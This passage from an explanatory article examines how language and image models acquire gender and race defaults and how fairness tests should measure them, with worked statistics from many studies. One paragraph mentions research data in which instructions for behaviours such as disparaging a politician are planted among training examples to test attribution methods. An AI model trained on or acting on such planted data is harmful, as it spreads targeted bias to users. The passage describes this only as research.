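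The formula is easy to check on the earlier example of 100 pictures captioned "CEO", 75 of them of men. The model has one adjustable number, its score for a man, and f is the probability of a man. H is 100 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 18.75, and f changes by 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875 for each unit of the score. A picture of a man has a slope of −0.25, so removing one changes f by 0.1875 × (−0.25) / 18.75 = −0.0025, which takes the share of men from 75% to 74.75%. Retraining on the remaining 99 pictures would give 74/99, also about 74.75%. A picture of a woman has a slope of 0.75, so removing one raises the share of men by 0.75 percentage points.

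The same example shows why influence functions work poorly for defaults. All 75 pictures of men have the same small influence, so a list of the ten that do most to raise the share of men would be arbitrary. In a dataset of a million pictures with the same proportions, each picture's influence would be 10,000 times smaller. Adding up the influences doesn't solve the problem, because the formula is accurate only for small changes. If someone removed 50 of the 75 pictures of men, the sum would give a fall to 62.5%, but the remaining 25 pictures of men and 25 of women would give 50%.

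In a real network, H has a row and a column for every weight. Liu and colleagues call influence functions intractable for training data of trillions of tokens, although approximations can make them usable at larger scales. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) applies one to Dolly, a small model whose pretraining and fine-tuning data are both public. It traces a stereotyped answer from the fine-tuned model back to examples in the pretraining data. To keep the calculation manageable, the paper estimates the pretraining part of H from about 0.33% of that data. A default is a rate over many answers, and such a trace covers only one of them.

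Researchers often test attribution methods on behaviour that comes from a small set of training examples. One test in *TRAK* (2023) is to find the abstracts that state a particular fact. *f-INE* (2025), which tries to allow for the randomness of training, uses data in which 50 instructions for each target behaviour, such as disparaging Joe Biden, are planted among ordinary ones. A hidden set of 50 stories about women executives would be a similar target. Millions of news reports that mention male executives in passing are much harder to find this way, because no small group of them makes a visible difference to the model's behaviour.

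### Comparing training stages

A researcher with copies of a model saved at different stages of training can give each copy the same prompts and count who appears in the outputs. If the default changes between two copies by more than chance would produce, the training between them must have changed it.

*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) compares four versions of the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3: the base model and those saved after supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning. The four versions wrote 9,600 stories about workers in 15 occupations, from prompts that gave the person's job and education but not their gender. Another language model then labelled each main character as male, female or neither.

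Among stories with a gendered character, the odds that the character was a woman were 2.31 times the base model's after fine-tuning, 2.77 times after preference optimisation and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning. If the same ratios applied to a job that the base model gave to men 75% of the time, men's share would fall to 56%, 52% and 49%. In a preliminary check of 84 occupations, the base model already chose women more often than their share of US employment in nearly all of them, so the shift didn't correct a shortage of women.

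The largest change, at fine-tuning, is the least certain. Gadhia and colleagues asked the later copies to write a story, but gave the base model an unfinished first-person text to continue because it had not learned to follow instructions. Part of the jump may therefore come from the prompt. The labelling model could also have made more mistakes on first-person text, which often contains no gendered pronouns. The three later copies received identical prompts, but their estimates have wide, overlapping confidence intervals. The odds of a woman also fell as the temperature rose, so stages can be compared reliably only if the sampling settings stay fixed.

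Gadhia and colleagues searched the fine-tuning data for an explanation. Words for women were 7.7% more common than words for men, too small a difference to explain the shift, and most mentions of the 15 occupations were about men. Something else in fine-tuning, or the change of prompt, must be responsible.

A clearer result would still not reveal what the developers intended. They might have wanted more women in the stories, chosen examples for clarity or helpfulness without counting women and men, or used examples from an earlier model that already favoured women. Each of these would move the default in the same direction. The narrowing that Jang and colleagues followed through OLMo 2's stages does not reveal the developers' intent either.

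In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026), Yahia, Zhou and colleagues tested more than 780 copies of open language models. They found that bias appeared early in pretraining and then stayed roughly level, which seems at first to contradict the Olmo 3 result. In the 1-billion-weight OLMo 2, bias rose most steeply in the first 7% of pretraining. Over the same period, the model's preferences came to match which words occurred together unusually often in its training text. Post-training had little effect on the overall scores.

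The two studies measured different things. Yahia and colleagues compared the probabilities of paired sentences, using CrowS-Pairs and a similar test. In one pair, the first sentence describes Italy as full of lazy people and the second as full of diligent people, so both concern the same group. A model could start writing about women more often in every occupation without changing its score on pairs like this.

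A default for a job combines how common each gender is overall with how strongly the job is associated with each. In odds,

P(man | CEO) / P(woman | CEO) = [P(man) / P(woman)] × [P(CEO | man) / P(CEO | woman)].

Suppose a model's characters are half men and half women, and its men are three times as likely as its women to be CEOs. Men then make up 75% of its CEOs. If post-training doubles the number of women relative to men, but men are still three times as likely as women to be CEOs, the ratio of male to female CEOs falls from 3 to 1.5 and men's share falls to 60%. Gadhia and colleagues describe roughly this pattern, in which women became more common across occupations while the base model's occupational stereotypes persisted. It would also fit the nearly level scores that Yahia and colleagues found, although the two studies used different versions of OLMo.

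### Following a preference through the network

Post-training might change how a model produces a preference without changing the preference's size. To check for this, Yahia and colleagues used activation patching. This method replaces some of a network's activations, which are the numbers it calculates at each layer for each token in a sentence.

The researchers first ran a pair of sentences normally and recorded the activations. They then added random noise to the word for the person or group, which weakened the model's preference for the stereotyped sentence. In a third run they kept the noise but restored the original activation at a single token and layer. The share of the preference that returned is

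(restored − noisy) / (normal − noisy),

where each term is the average difference between the log-probabilities of the stereotyped and opposite sentences. If the preference is 0.20 normally, 0.05 with noise and 0.17 after the restoration, the result is 0.12/0.15, or 80%. A large share means that the restored activation carries much of the preference.

Yahia and colleagues ran this test on base and post-trained versions of three small models (OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2), each with 1 to 1.5 billion weights. The activations that mattered were in much the same places before and after post-training. When the researchers inserted activations from each version into the other, they restored about as much of the preference as the receiving model's own activations did, so post-training had kept the internal representation in a usable form.

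The size of the preference did change, though not in a consistent direction. For stereotypes about professions, it rose by 14.1% in OLMo 2 and 9.7% in Qwen2.5 but fell by 8.9% in Llama 3.2. Preferences about race fell slightly in all three models.

Because the researchers intervened in the calculation, their results support a causal claim about which activations carry a preference. The results don't show which training examples produced that preference. They also come from prepared sentences and from models that the researchers didn't train to follow a rule about who appears. A useful test would be to train such a rule into one copy of a model, then check whether patching can distinguish it from a copy that learned the same default from ordinary text. If the rule mostly reused representations from pretraining, the two copies might be similar internally.

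### Crossing two models with two instruction sets

Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning doesn't show how much of the change comes from the new data and how much from the model itself, since the same data might have changed another model differently. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) addressed this in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* with a method they call cross-tuning, in which they fine-tuned each of two pretrained models on each of two instruction datasets.

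The researchers fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction sets. Tulu-2 consists mainly of conversations, while Flan combines more than 1,000 language tasks. The researchers cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. They trained each of the four combinations with three random seeds, which set the starting values and the order of the data, for a total of 12 fine-tuned models.

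The researchers tested the models for 32 cognitive biases, such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences an estimate. One question asked what share of some testing equipment to allocate to a new procedure. Another version first asked whether the share should be more than 74%. The bias score was the difference between the two answers, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. For each of 30 of the biases, the researchers used 200 scenarios with five variations each, for a total of 30,000 test cases.

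Changing only the random seed noticeably changed the scores. OLMo models trained on Tulu-2 scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 for status quo bias with the three seeds. Averages were steadier, and for about two thirds of the biases, the combined result from three seeds agreed with the original, fully fine-tuned model by the researchers' criteria.

Itzhak and colleagues then treated each model's scores as a point in space and asked which models lay close together. They grouped the models by pretrained model or by instruction set and calculated the silhouette score of each grouping. For one model, this score is

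s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is its average distance from the others in its group and b is its average distance from those in the other group. A score of 1 means perfectly tight, separate groups, and 0 means that the grouping makes no difference. The table includes a check on six models that other groups had fine-tuned from Llama 2 and Mistral, using Tulu-2 or a set of conversations called ShareGPT.

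| How the models are grouped | One score per bias | One score per scenario | Llama 2 and Mistral, one score per scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.014 | 0.006 | −0.001 |
| By instruction set | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.014 |
| By pretrained model | 0.104 | 0.066 | 0.096 |
| By an algorithm looking for two clusters | 0.104 | 0.052 | 0.089 |

Grouping by pretrained model always worked better than grouping by instruction set, and at least as well as the algorithm's own clusters. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that these biases come mainly from pretraining. The comparison supports ranking pretraining above the instruction set, but all the groupings scored close to zero. With one score per bias, models that shared a pretrained model were on average 1.183 apart, only about 11% less than the 1.327 between models that didn't. The instruction set also had a statistically significant effect when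 the researchers used separate scores for each scenario.

Most of the 32 biases have nothing to do with gender, race or age. One is stereotyping, but its average scores in the four combinations were 0.00, 0.02, −0.06 and −0.01. The researchers treat scores in this range as indistinguishable from zero, so there was no clear demographic bias to trace to either source. The study makes it more plausible that defaults about people also come mainly from pretraining, but it doesn't test this.

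Neither instruction set was designed to teach a rule about people. If a developer wrote thousands of stories in which half the executives were women, the instruction data might matter much more. The researchers trained small added sets of weights instead of the whole network. This method, called LoRA, uses less computation but may limit how much fine-tuning can change. The Llama 2 and Mistral models were fully fine-tuned and showed the same pattern, so LoRA's limits are a less likely explanation.

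A better test for defaults would be to fine-tune each of two base models separately on two versions of an instruction set, identical except for the genders of the executives. If both models moved towards the gender split in the examples, the instruction data would be the cause, but if each model kept its own split with either version, the cause would be pretraining.

### Retraining on different data

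OLMo-7B and T5-11B differ in architecture, size and pretraining data, so cross-tuning can't show which of these matters. Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, separated these factors statistically in 131 existing CLIP models. They measured how closely each model associated different groups, such as young and old people, with pleasant or unpleasant words and images. Which of 26 datasets a model was trained on predicted these associations better than anything else they examined, and architecture made little difference.

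Datasets that developers had filtered to improve performance tended to produce stronger biases. If the filtering is the cause, this is a side effect like the one OpenAI found in DALL·E 2. But the researchers compared existing models, and the datasets may have differed in other ways that matter. And their test measures associations with pleasantness, not who appears in a picture of a CEO.

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues changed the data themselves. For *CLIP the Bias* (Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues, 2024), they trained more than 150 CLIP models at Google DeepMind on original and rebalanced data. They distinguished representation bias, which concerns how often a group appears, from association bias, which concerns what it appears with. For one gender and one job, these are

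representation bias = |target share of men − actual share of men|

association bias = |P(job | man) − P(job | woman)|.

Suppose a dataset has 100 pictures of CEOs, 75 of them men, and 100 pictures of nurses, 25 of them men. Half of all the people are men, so with a target of 50% the representation bias is zero. But 75% of the men are CEOs, compared with 25% of the women, so the association bias is 0.5. Keeping 25 men and 25 women in each job would remove the association bias but discard half the pictures. The researchers' algorithm searched for a selection that reduced both biases, and could keep about 90% of their data.

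To test whether the timing of the change matters, they trained some models on balanced data first and the original data afterwards, and others in the opposite order. Each model was trained on a billion image-caption pairs. Representation bias depended mainly on the data used last, even when it was only 10% of the training. Association bias changed gradually with the total time spent on balanced data, regardless of the order.

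A default for "CEO" depends on both how many women appear overall and how strongly the model associates men with executives, as the formula for odds shows. CLIP models only match pictures to captions, but if generative models behave like them, a short final stage of training on balanced data could quickly change the overall number of women while leaving much of the association in place. The Olmo 3 stories fit this pattern.

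Balancing the data from the start didn't remove the association either. The researchers showed SigLIP, a newer relative of CLIP, a picture of a man and a picture of a woman and had it choose which one showed someone in a given job. For the most lopsided job in one set of face photographs, the gap between how often it chose the man and how often it chose the woman was 38.8 percentage points after training on the original data and 29.9 points after training on balanced data. Even with balanced data, it still chose one gender about 65% of the time.

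Indirect associations could explain part of the remaining bias. For example, "CEO" may be linked to men through "boardroom". Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tried to remove such links by also balancing objects such as computers and briefcases. This reduced representation bias further but made association bias worse, probably because the algorithm couldn't satisfy all the conditions at once.

More recent experiments use language models. Nadkarni and colleagues' pronoun swaps changed associations directly, but only for selected occupations and over a short stretch of training. Yahia and colleagues compared broader changes, using 25 existing models, each with a billion weights, that differed only in their pretraining data. Removing text from the discussion site Reddit moved the gender scores closer to neutral on two tests. The race scores moved in opposite directions on the two tests, so the removal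 would look helpful on one and harmful on the other.

Some of these differences may be noise. In a separate comparison, Yahia and colleagues examined ten smaller models trained on the same data with different seeds, and their overall CrowS-Pairs scores had a standard deviation of 1.21 percentage points. If the larger models vary as much, the difference between two training runs on identical data would have a standard deviation of about 1.7 points (1.21 × √2). One quality filter raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.70 points on one collection of text and lowered it by 1.85 points on another. Taken alone, the rise is probably real, but the fall could easily be due to chance. Scores for single types of bias are even less stable. Those for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19.44 points between seeds.

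Altered data could also make a model worse in general, so Nadkarni and colleagues measured accuracy on facts they had not targeted and found that it barely changed.

### A procedure for "a CEO"

Olmo 3 is open enough for a complete investigation, but researchers would need to collect new stories because the closest occupation to "CEO" in the study by Gadhia and colleagues was "entrepreneur".

Researchers would begin by giving every copy of the model the same unfinished text, such as "This is a story about the CEO of a large company", at the same temperature. With 1,000 stories per copy, if 25% of the CEOs are women, that share has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. The researchers should count stories that don't reveal the CEO's gender separately, because a shift to neutral language could otherwise look like a change in the balance of men and women. They should also repeat the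 test with several openings, and give the post-trained copies an ordinary request to measure how much the prompt format matters.

Suppose the share of women among CEOs whose gender a model specifies rises sharply after supervised fine-tuning. The shares of women in other jobs can help identify the kind of change. The table gives invented shares for a base model and three possible results of fine-tuning.

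| | CEO | Mechanic | Nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 25% | 5% | 90% |
| A general shift that multiplies the odds of a woman by 2.31 | 44% | 11% | 95% |
| An even split in every job | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| A change confined to executives | 50% | 5% | 90% |

A general shift could easily be a side effect. An even split between men and women in very different jobs is hard to explain without a rule. A change confined to executives suggests that the fine-tuning data differ for executives, in which case the researchers could search the 2.1 million fine-tuning examples for executives and count the men and women among them.

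To test whether the executive examples are the cause, researchers would repeat the fine-tuning without them, using the same base model and at least three seeds. They would compare the results with runs that leave out the same number of randomly chosen examples. If women's share of CEOs rose from 25% to 44% in the original run but only to 27% without the executive examples, those examples would account for most of the rise. If it still reached 43%, the cause would lie elsewhere in the fine-tuning stage, and the researchers could remove other groups of examples in turn.

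Explaining the 25% in the base model would take a separate experiment. The researchers would start from a copy of the model saved early in pretraining, swap the pronouns in documents that mention chief executives, and repeat the next stretch of training with and without the swap. They would also test mechanics and nurses, to check that the swap hadn't made one pronoun more common everywhere. If the gap between executives and other jobs were narrower with the swap, the documents would be part of the cause, though a short rerun couldn't measure how much all of pretraining contributed.

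By this point the researchers might know which examples raised the share of women, but not why those examples contain so many women. To find out whether the cause was a rule the designers wrote, a side effect or an earlier model's default, they would need the developers' records, such as the instructions given to the people or models that wrote the stories.

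## What should a fairness test compare the outputs with?

To judge how many women a model should draw as scientists, a tester needs a baseline. Even a complete explanation of why the model draws so few would not provide one. The same pictures can be far from one baseline and close to another.

In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, for example, Gupta and Brown (2026) audited four versions of Stable Diffusion on 20 occupations. With each version, they generated 100 pictures per occupation, 20 from each of five prompt wordings. A program called DeepFace then labelled the person in each picture as a man or a woman. Women made up between 1% and 18% of the scientists, depending on the version.

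### One set of scientists, several verdicts

Gupta and Brown compared these results with US labour statistics for 2023, in which women held 48% of jobs in the life, physical and social sciences. Women's share in the outputs is 30 to 47 percentage points lower, though other baselines give very different gaps.

| Baseline for "scientist" | Women | Outputs, at 1% to 18% women |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | 32 to 49 points lower |
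| World population | about 50% | 32 to 49 points lower |
| US life, physical and social scientists aged 25 to 54, 2024 | 55% | 37 to 54 points lower |
| US life, physical and social scientists, 2023 | 48% | 30 to 47 points lower |
| US scientists, including computing and mathematics, 2017 | 34% | 16 to 33 points lower |
| US physicists | about 20% | 2 to 19 points lower |
| US natural scientists, 1983 | 20% | 2 to 19 points lower |
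| US life and physical scientists, 1970 | 14% | 13 points lower to 4 points higher |
| Training pictures captioned "scientist" | not known | not known |

The recent figures differ mainly because they count different people. The 55% comes from *Occupations by gender*, a brief from the American Institute for Boys and Men that leaves out workers under 25 or over 54. The 34% comes from the National Science Foundation's *Science and Engineering Indicators*, which also counts computer and mathematical scientists, a large and mostly male group. Within the social sciences, *Indicators* reports that women are 21% of economists and 69% of psychologists.

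The outputs come closest to the workforce of about 1970. *Census Bureau Reports Women's Employment in Science, Tech, Engineering and Math Jobs* (2013) puts women at 14% of life and physical scientists and 17% of social scientists in 1970. By 2011 those shares had reached 41% and 61%. AIBM's figures, which cover the same broad group of occupations as the audit, put women at 13% in 1968. *Women, Minorities, and Persons with Disabilities in Science and Engineering* (2004) lists 73,000 women among the 357,000 natural scientists in 1983, or 20%. The Stable Diffusion version with the most women scientists, at 18%, therefore resembles the workforce of the 1970s. The version with the fewest, at 1%, is well below even the 1968 figure.

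This resemblance doesn't show that the model learned from pictures taken in the 1970s, because sampling could exaggerate a smaller imbalance in recent photographs. If 30% of the scientists in its training pictures were women, sampling that squared the odds would reduce their share to about 16%.

### The case for and against each baseline

Under an equal-shares baseline, a model should draw as many women as men in every job. This baseline requires no statistics and no decision about which country or year the prompt refers to, and it keeps a job's history from limiting who is shown doing it. But a model that drew 96% of construction workers as men would count as badly biased, although women hold only 4% of those jobs in the United States. For race, the target also depends on how the tester divides people into groups. If white people are one of four groups, equal shares would make 25% of the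 people drawn white, compared with 14% if they are one of seven.

The world's population gives nearly the same target for gender, but a different one for race. OpenAI chose the world's population as the target for DALL·E 2 in 2022. It suits a product with users everywhere and a prompt like "a person", which names no place. It suits "a scientist" less well, because the world's scientists may not have the same mix of races as the world's people. Countries also define race differently, so there is no agreed global count of people by race.

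A fairness test could compare the outputs with today's workforce, because people may take pictures of a job as evidence of who does it. If they do, pictures that match the statistics won't mislead them. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, the survey by Smith and colleagues, calls this proportional representation and cites work by Naik and Nushi in which only 8 of 43 occupations came within five points of US figures. The objection to this standard is that it keeps repeating whatever exclusion shaped the workforce. The statistics also have to match the word in the prompt. For "cleaner", Gupta and Brown used 46% women, a weighted average of about 29% for janitors and 89% for maids and housekeepers. The models drew 8% to 20% women, which is 9 to 21 points too low if the prompt means a janitor and 69 to 81 points too low if it means a housekeeper.

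The choice of country matters too. Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026), in *BAFIS*, compared five image models with German employment statistics and found no more bias in the images than in the workforce, unlike earlier comparisons with US figures. In technical and engineering jobs, four of the five models drew a smaller share of men than the German workforce has. One of the four, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, drew too few women compared with US figures in Gupta and Brown's audit. The two studies also used different occupations, wordings and classifiers, so the country may not explain all of the disagreement. A quarter of the German prompts used feminine job titles, such as *Buchhalterin* for a woman accountant, which would have raised the share of women if the comparison included them.

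The demographics of a past decade are the right baseline when the prompt specifies that decade, as in "a chemist in a 1950s laboratory". For an undated prompt, that baseline would treat an old exclusion as the norm. Reliable figures are also scarce for most times and places. *Synthetic History* (2025), a test of how image models depict the past, covers periods and activities too broad for its researchers to establish a factual baseline. They used a language model's estimates of plausible demographics instead, and acknowledge that these inherit the language model's biases. An image model could therefore score well by sharing those biases.

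The training data are the only baseline that can show whether a model has enlarged an imbalance. Gupta and Brown call the gaps they found between outputs and the workforce "amplification gaps", but they did not count the women in the training pictures, so the gaps don't show whether the models enlarged an imbalance in the training data. If 10% of the training pictures of scientists showed women, a model that drew women 10% of the time would have amplified nothing but would still be 38 points below women's share of the workforce. The training data are a poor standard of fairness, however, because a model can match a very lopsided collection perfectly. Outsiders also can't see the training data for most commercial models.

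The last candidate is the user's purpose for the picture. Someone illustrating a history of physics in the 1930s needs mostly men. A school that wants more girls to study physics may prefer mostly women, and an engineer collecting faces to test recognition software needs many faces from every group, however rare that group is in the job. This baseline fits why people make pictures, but few prompts state a purpose. It also lets a developer defend almost any result afterwards by imagining a user who wanted it. A tester can limit that by writing the purpose into the prompt and fixing the target before generating any pictures.

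Some tests set no target for each group's share of the outputs. Smith and colleagues describe performance parity, which requires a model to do equally well for every group. For example, it should follow the prompt "a woman scientist" as accurately as "a man scientist" and draw both equally sharply. A model could pass such a test and still draw only men for "a scientist".

### Are newer models fairer?

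Gupta and Brown conclude that bias did not fall steadily across successive versions of Stable Diffusion. In their figures, how the versions rank depends on the baseline.

| Version | Men, all 20 occupations | Average distance from an even split within each occupation | Average shortfall of women against the US workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 77.0% | 28.9 points | 27.1 points |
| 2.1 | 77.3% | 31.5 points | 27.6 points |
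| XL | 81.0% | 32.5 points | 31.2 points |
| 3 Medium | 70.1% | 29.1 points | 20.4 points |

Stable Diffusion XL does worst on every measure. 3 Medium is clearly the best of the four when outputs are compared with the workforce, but it is no better than 1.5, the oldest, when they are compared with an even split within each occupation.

This is because 3 Medium's extra women appear in jobs that women already dominate, such as teaching and social work, and not in jobs such as engineering or flying planes. In the ten historically female occupations, men fell from about 60% of the pictures in version 1.5 to 45% in 3 Medium. In the ten historically male occupations, men's share, inferred from the overall figures, was about 94% in 1.5 and 95% in 3 Medium. A tester who wants pictures to match the workforce would count this as progress, but one who wants even splits would not.

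The result for Stable Diffusion XL may partly reflect the size of the pictures. Gupta and Brown generated them all at 512 by 512 pixels to suit their hardware, but XL and 3 Medium were designed for pictures twice as wide and high.

They also tested OpenAI's GPT-image-1 on five jobs. Averaged over the jobs, 70% of the people in its pictures were men, compared with about 84% for the Stable Diffusion versions. The test used only 20 pictures per job and one prompt wording, so it is weak evidence that commercial models do better.

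### Describing the world and treating people alike

The choice between the workforce and equal shares reflects two different aims: describing the world correctly, which sometimes means stating that groups differ, and treating people alike, which usually means ignoring group differences. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that fairness tests for language models have mostly rewarded equal treatment and neglected correct description.

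Fairness tests can be divided into three kinds. Descriptive tests have factual answers, such as which groups are overrepresented in an occupation. Normative tests depend on a value that the tester should state, such as that lenders should ignore race. Correlation tests, such as having a model complete "The woman worked as" or draw "a scientist", look for associations without specifying whether the output should reflect the world as it is or as it should be. Choosing a baseline turns a correlation test into a descriptive or normative one, so the result is incomplete unless the tester explains that choice.

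Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 earlier fairness benchmarks and found that a model could get a perfect score on 32 of them by never distinguishing between groups. They wrote eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In half of each set, the right answer distinguishes between two groups. For example, US law lets a synagogue prefer Jewish candidates when hiring an executive director. In the other half, the right answer treats the groups the same.

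They scored the models on two measures:

difference awareness = A / (A + B + C)

contextual awareness = A / (A + D + E)

For questions where the groups differ, A is the number of correct answers, B the number that pick the wrong group, and C the number that wrongly treat the groups as the same. For questions where the groups should be treated alike, D and E count the answers that pick one group or the other. Suppose a model correctly answers 600 of 1,000 questions where the groups differ and wrongly picks a group in 200 of 1,000 where they should be treated alike. Its difference awareness is 0.6 and its contextual awareness is 600/800, or 0.75. A model that always answered "no difference" would get every question of the second kind right, but its difference awareness would be zero.

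In late 2024, the researchers tested ten models, including versions of GPT-4, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. Google's Gemma-2 9b and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on two popular older benchmarks but rarely above 0.75 on the new measures. More capable models scored higher on contextual awareness but not on difference awareness.

Telling models to be unbiased usually lowered their difference awareness. In one type of error, a model correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation, but after an instruction to avoid bias, it answered that neither men nor women were. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences made them find differences where there were none. The researchers doubt that any single prompt can tell a model when to distinguish between groups.

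Wang and colleagues recommend letting users choose when a request leaves the aim open. Google Translate does this by offering both "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor" for a Turkish sentence that doesn't specify gender. An image product could similarly let users choose between a typical group of scientists and a balanced one.

### What diversity instructions cost in accuracy

The same conflict appears in pictures when a rule meant for generic people also affects historical ones, as it did in Gemini in 2024. In *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured the loss of factual accuracy in two systems of the time, DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0. They assembled 756 cases, each a group of people in a historical event, such as the Founding Fathers of the United States. GPT-4o used passages from Wikipedia to label which races or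 genders had taken part. Two people checked 130 cases and judged about 93% of the labels correct.

The researchers asked for pictures of each group with and without an instruction to show diverse people, then had a classifier label every face. One of their accuracy scores is the share of possible groups that a picture correctly includes or leaves out. The classifier uses seven racial groups, so if everyone at an event was white and the picture shows white and Black people, six of the seven are right and the score is 86%.

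Two diversity instructions reduced factual accuracy by an average of 11.03% in relative terms, not 11.03 percentage points. The results for race in DALL·E 3 are clearer.

| Prompt | First diversity instruction | Second diversity instruction |
|---|---|---|
| No diversity instruction | 64.9% | 64.9% |
| Diversity instruction | 56.6% | 56.4% |
| With step-by-step reasoning added | 64.8% | 62.9% |
| With retrieved historical facts added | 68.6% | 69.5% |

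DALL·E 3 was often wrong even without the diversity instructions, so such rules don't explain every historical error. When a language model first looked up who had taken part and added this to the prompt, accuracy rose above its original level. That gain may be somewhat inflated, because the added facts and the correct answers both came from Wikipedia.

Classifier errors also lower these scores, especially in crowded pictures. A classifier that labels each face correctly 95% of the time has a 40% chance of mislabeling at least one face in a picture of ten. A single mistake can add a group that nobody would see in the picture.

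Later work suggests that this drawback is avoidable. Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overcorrection*, tested nine models on 60 short prompts. Twenty of these, such as "CEO", leave gender and race open. The other 40, such as "pope" or "samurai", imply a gender or a race. The researchers scored precision, the share of depicted groups that belong in the picture, and recall, the share of suitable groups that appear. In a simplified case, a model that draws only men for "CEO" has a precision of 100% and a recall of 50% for gender. One that draws both men and women for "pope" has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%.

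Most models had high precision and low recall, so they showed too little variety more often than they added it in the wrong place. Adobe's Firefly had the highest recall but also made more inappropriate changes than the others. It still ranked first on the combined precision and recall score, which weights both errors equally. A museum that needs accurate historical scenes might rank it much lower.

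Friedrich and colleagues then applied three corrections to Stable Diffusion 3.5. Adding gender and race at random improved recall but lowered precision. Both measures were highest when a language model, Llama 3, decided which features each prompt left open and rewrote it accordingly. The test used only 60 prompts, so it shows that variety and accuracy can improve together but not how often such a rewriter would fail in ordinary use. The correct answers also depend on the user's purpose. The test counts a woman as an error for "president of the United States", but a novelist writing about a future election might want one.

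### Sampling error and wording

A count of generated pictures is only an estimate. If a model's true share of women is p and someone generates n independent pictures, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

For a share near 50%, the margin of error is 22 points with 20 pictures, 9.8 points with 100 and 3.1 points with 1,000. If 18 of 100 pictured scientists are women, the true share could plausibly be from 12% to 27%. That range includes the workforce figures for 1968, 1970 and 1983, so the comparison with past decades is only approximate, but the gap between 18% and 48% is far too large to be due to chance.

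As with the CEO portraits, we can learn very little from a single picture. But a model that matched the 2023 workforce would produce all men in only about one of every 690 sets of ten pictures. The number of pictures a product shows at once also affects what users notice. If 18% of a model's pictures showed women, a set of four would contain no women 45% of the time, compared with 7% for a model that matched the workforce.

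Testing several wordings prevents one odd phrase from deciding the result, but it complicates the margin of error. Gupta and Brown measured how much the share of men in each occupation varied between their five wordings. The standard deviation averaged 9.6 points in Stable Diffusion 1.5, the oldest version, and 13.3 points in 3 Medium, and they conclude that newer versions are more sensitive to phrasing. However, with only 20 pictures per wording, chance alone could produce an average of up to about 9 points if the samples were independent, so Stable Diffusion 1.5 may hardly have been sensitive to wording at all.

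The usual margin of 9.8 points also applies only to the five chosen wordings. A tester who wants to generalise to all the ways people might ask for a scientist needs a wider one. If the share has a standard deviation of 13.3 points between wordings, the standard error is 13.3/√5, or 5.9 points. With so few wordings, the 95% margin is about 2.8 times the standard error, or nearly 17 points. Generating more pictures with the same five wordings would reduce this margin only a little, while adding new wordings would reduce it much more.

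A test can also vary the scene. In *ContextBias*, Kolli, Emami and colleagues (2026) asked four models for pictures of people in 92 occupations, with no setting, in a setting related to the job, and in an unrelated one. Across 66,240 pictures, the perceived demographics associated with a job mostly persisted even in unrelated settings. In three of the models, every dancer was labelled female in all three conditions. A test that uses only prompts with no setting might therefore measure such strong defaults reasonably well, but weaker ones could still shift with the scene.

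The language of the prompt can matter even more. In Klassert and colleagues' study, 68% of the faces that Stable Diffusion 3 Medium generated for English prompts were white, compared with 97% for German prompts.

### Classifier error

Larger samples don't correct mistakes in labelling. Suppose women are truly 10% of a model's scientists and a classifier labels both men and women correctly 95% of the time. It recognises 9.5 of every 10 women and mistakes 4.5 of every 90 men for women, so the count is 14%. In general,

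measured share = a × t + (1 − a) × (1 − t),

where t is the true share and a is the accuracy. Errors of this kind pull every count towards 50%, which makes a lopsided model look more balanced than it is. A measured 18% would correspond to a true share of about 14%.

Classifiers can also mislabel one gender more often than the other, and that may have happened in Gupta and Brown's audit. DeepFace labelled 40% of Stable Diffusion XL's nurses as men, but when Vandewiele and colleagues prompted the same image model for portraits of nurses, every one was a woman. Some of Gupta and Brown's prompts specified a workplace, which might explain part of the difference, but DeepFace may also have labelled many women as men. Gupta and Brown also used a setting that makes DeepFace return a label even when it can't find a face.

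Suppose, as a severe case, that DeepFace mistook 40% of women for men and never made the opposite mistake. Correcting for this would raise the highest share of women among the scientists from 18% to 30%, still well below 48%. But it would reverse another of the audit's main findings. Gupta and Brown report that men made up 57.6% of the people in historically female occupations, and the corrected figure would be about 29%.

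The researchers' own check is evidence against an error that large. One of them labelled 50 pictures by hand and disagreed with DeepFace on two, whereas the severe case would produce about eight disagreements. But agreement on 48 out of 50 is compatible with an accuracy anywhere from 86% to over 99%, and 50 pictures spread over 20 occupations are too few to show whether DeepFace made more mistakes on nurses. A better check would have several people label a few hundred pictures, including enough women from each version to measure the two kinds of mistake separately.

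Even a perfect classifier would record only perceived gender or race. Comparing its results with labour statistics, which count real people, assumes that viewers would sort the workforce by appearance into the same categories the statistics use. This is a reasonable approximation for men and women but much less reliable for race, and it leaves out people who are neither men nor women.

### Comparing pictures without labelling them

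*Stable Bias* (Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to study who appears in pictures without assigning each figure a gender or race. It tested DALL·E 2 and two early versions of Stable Diffusion.

They first generated 2,040 reference pictures from 68 prompts that stated an identity. The prompts combined various terms for ethnicity with "man", "woman", "non-binary person" or just "person", and placed everyone at work. A neural network converted each picture into a list of numbers, so that pictures of people who looked alike by the network's measure had similar lists. An algorithm then divided the reference pictures into 24 clusters.

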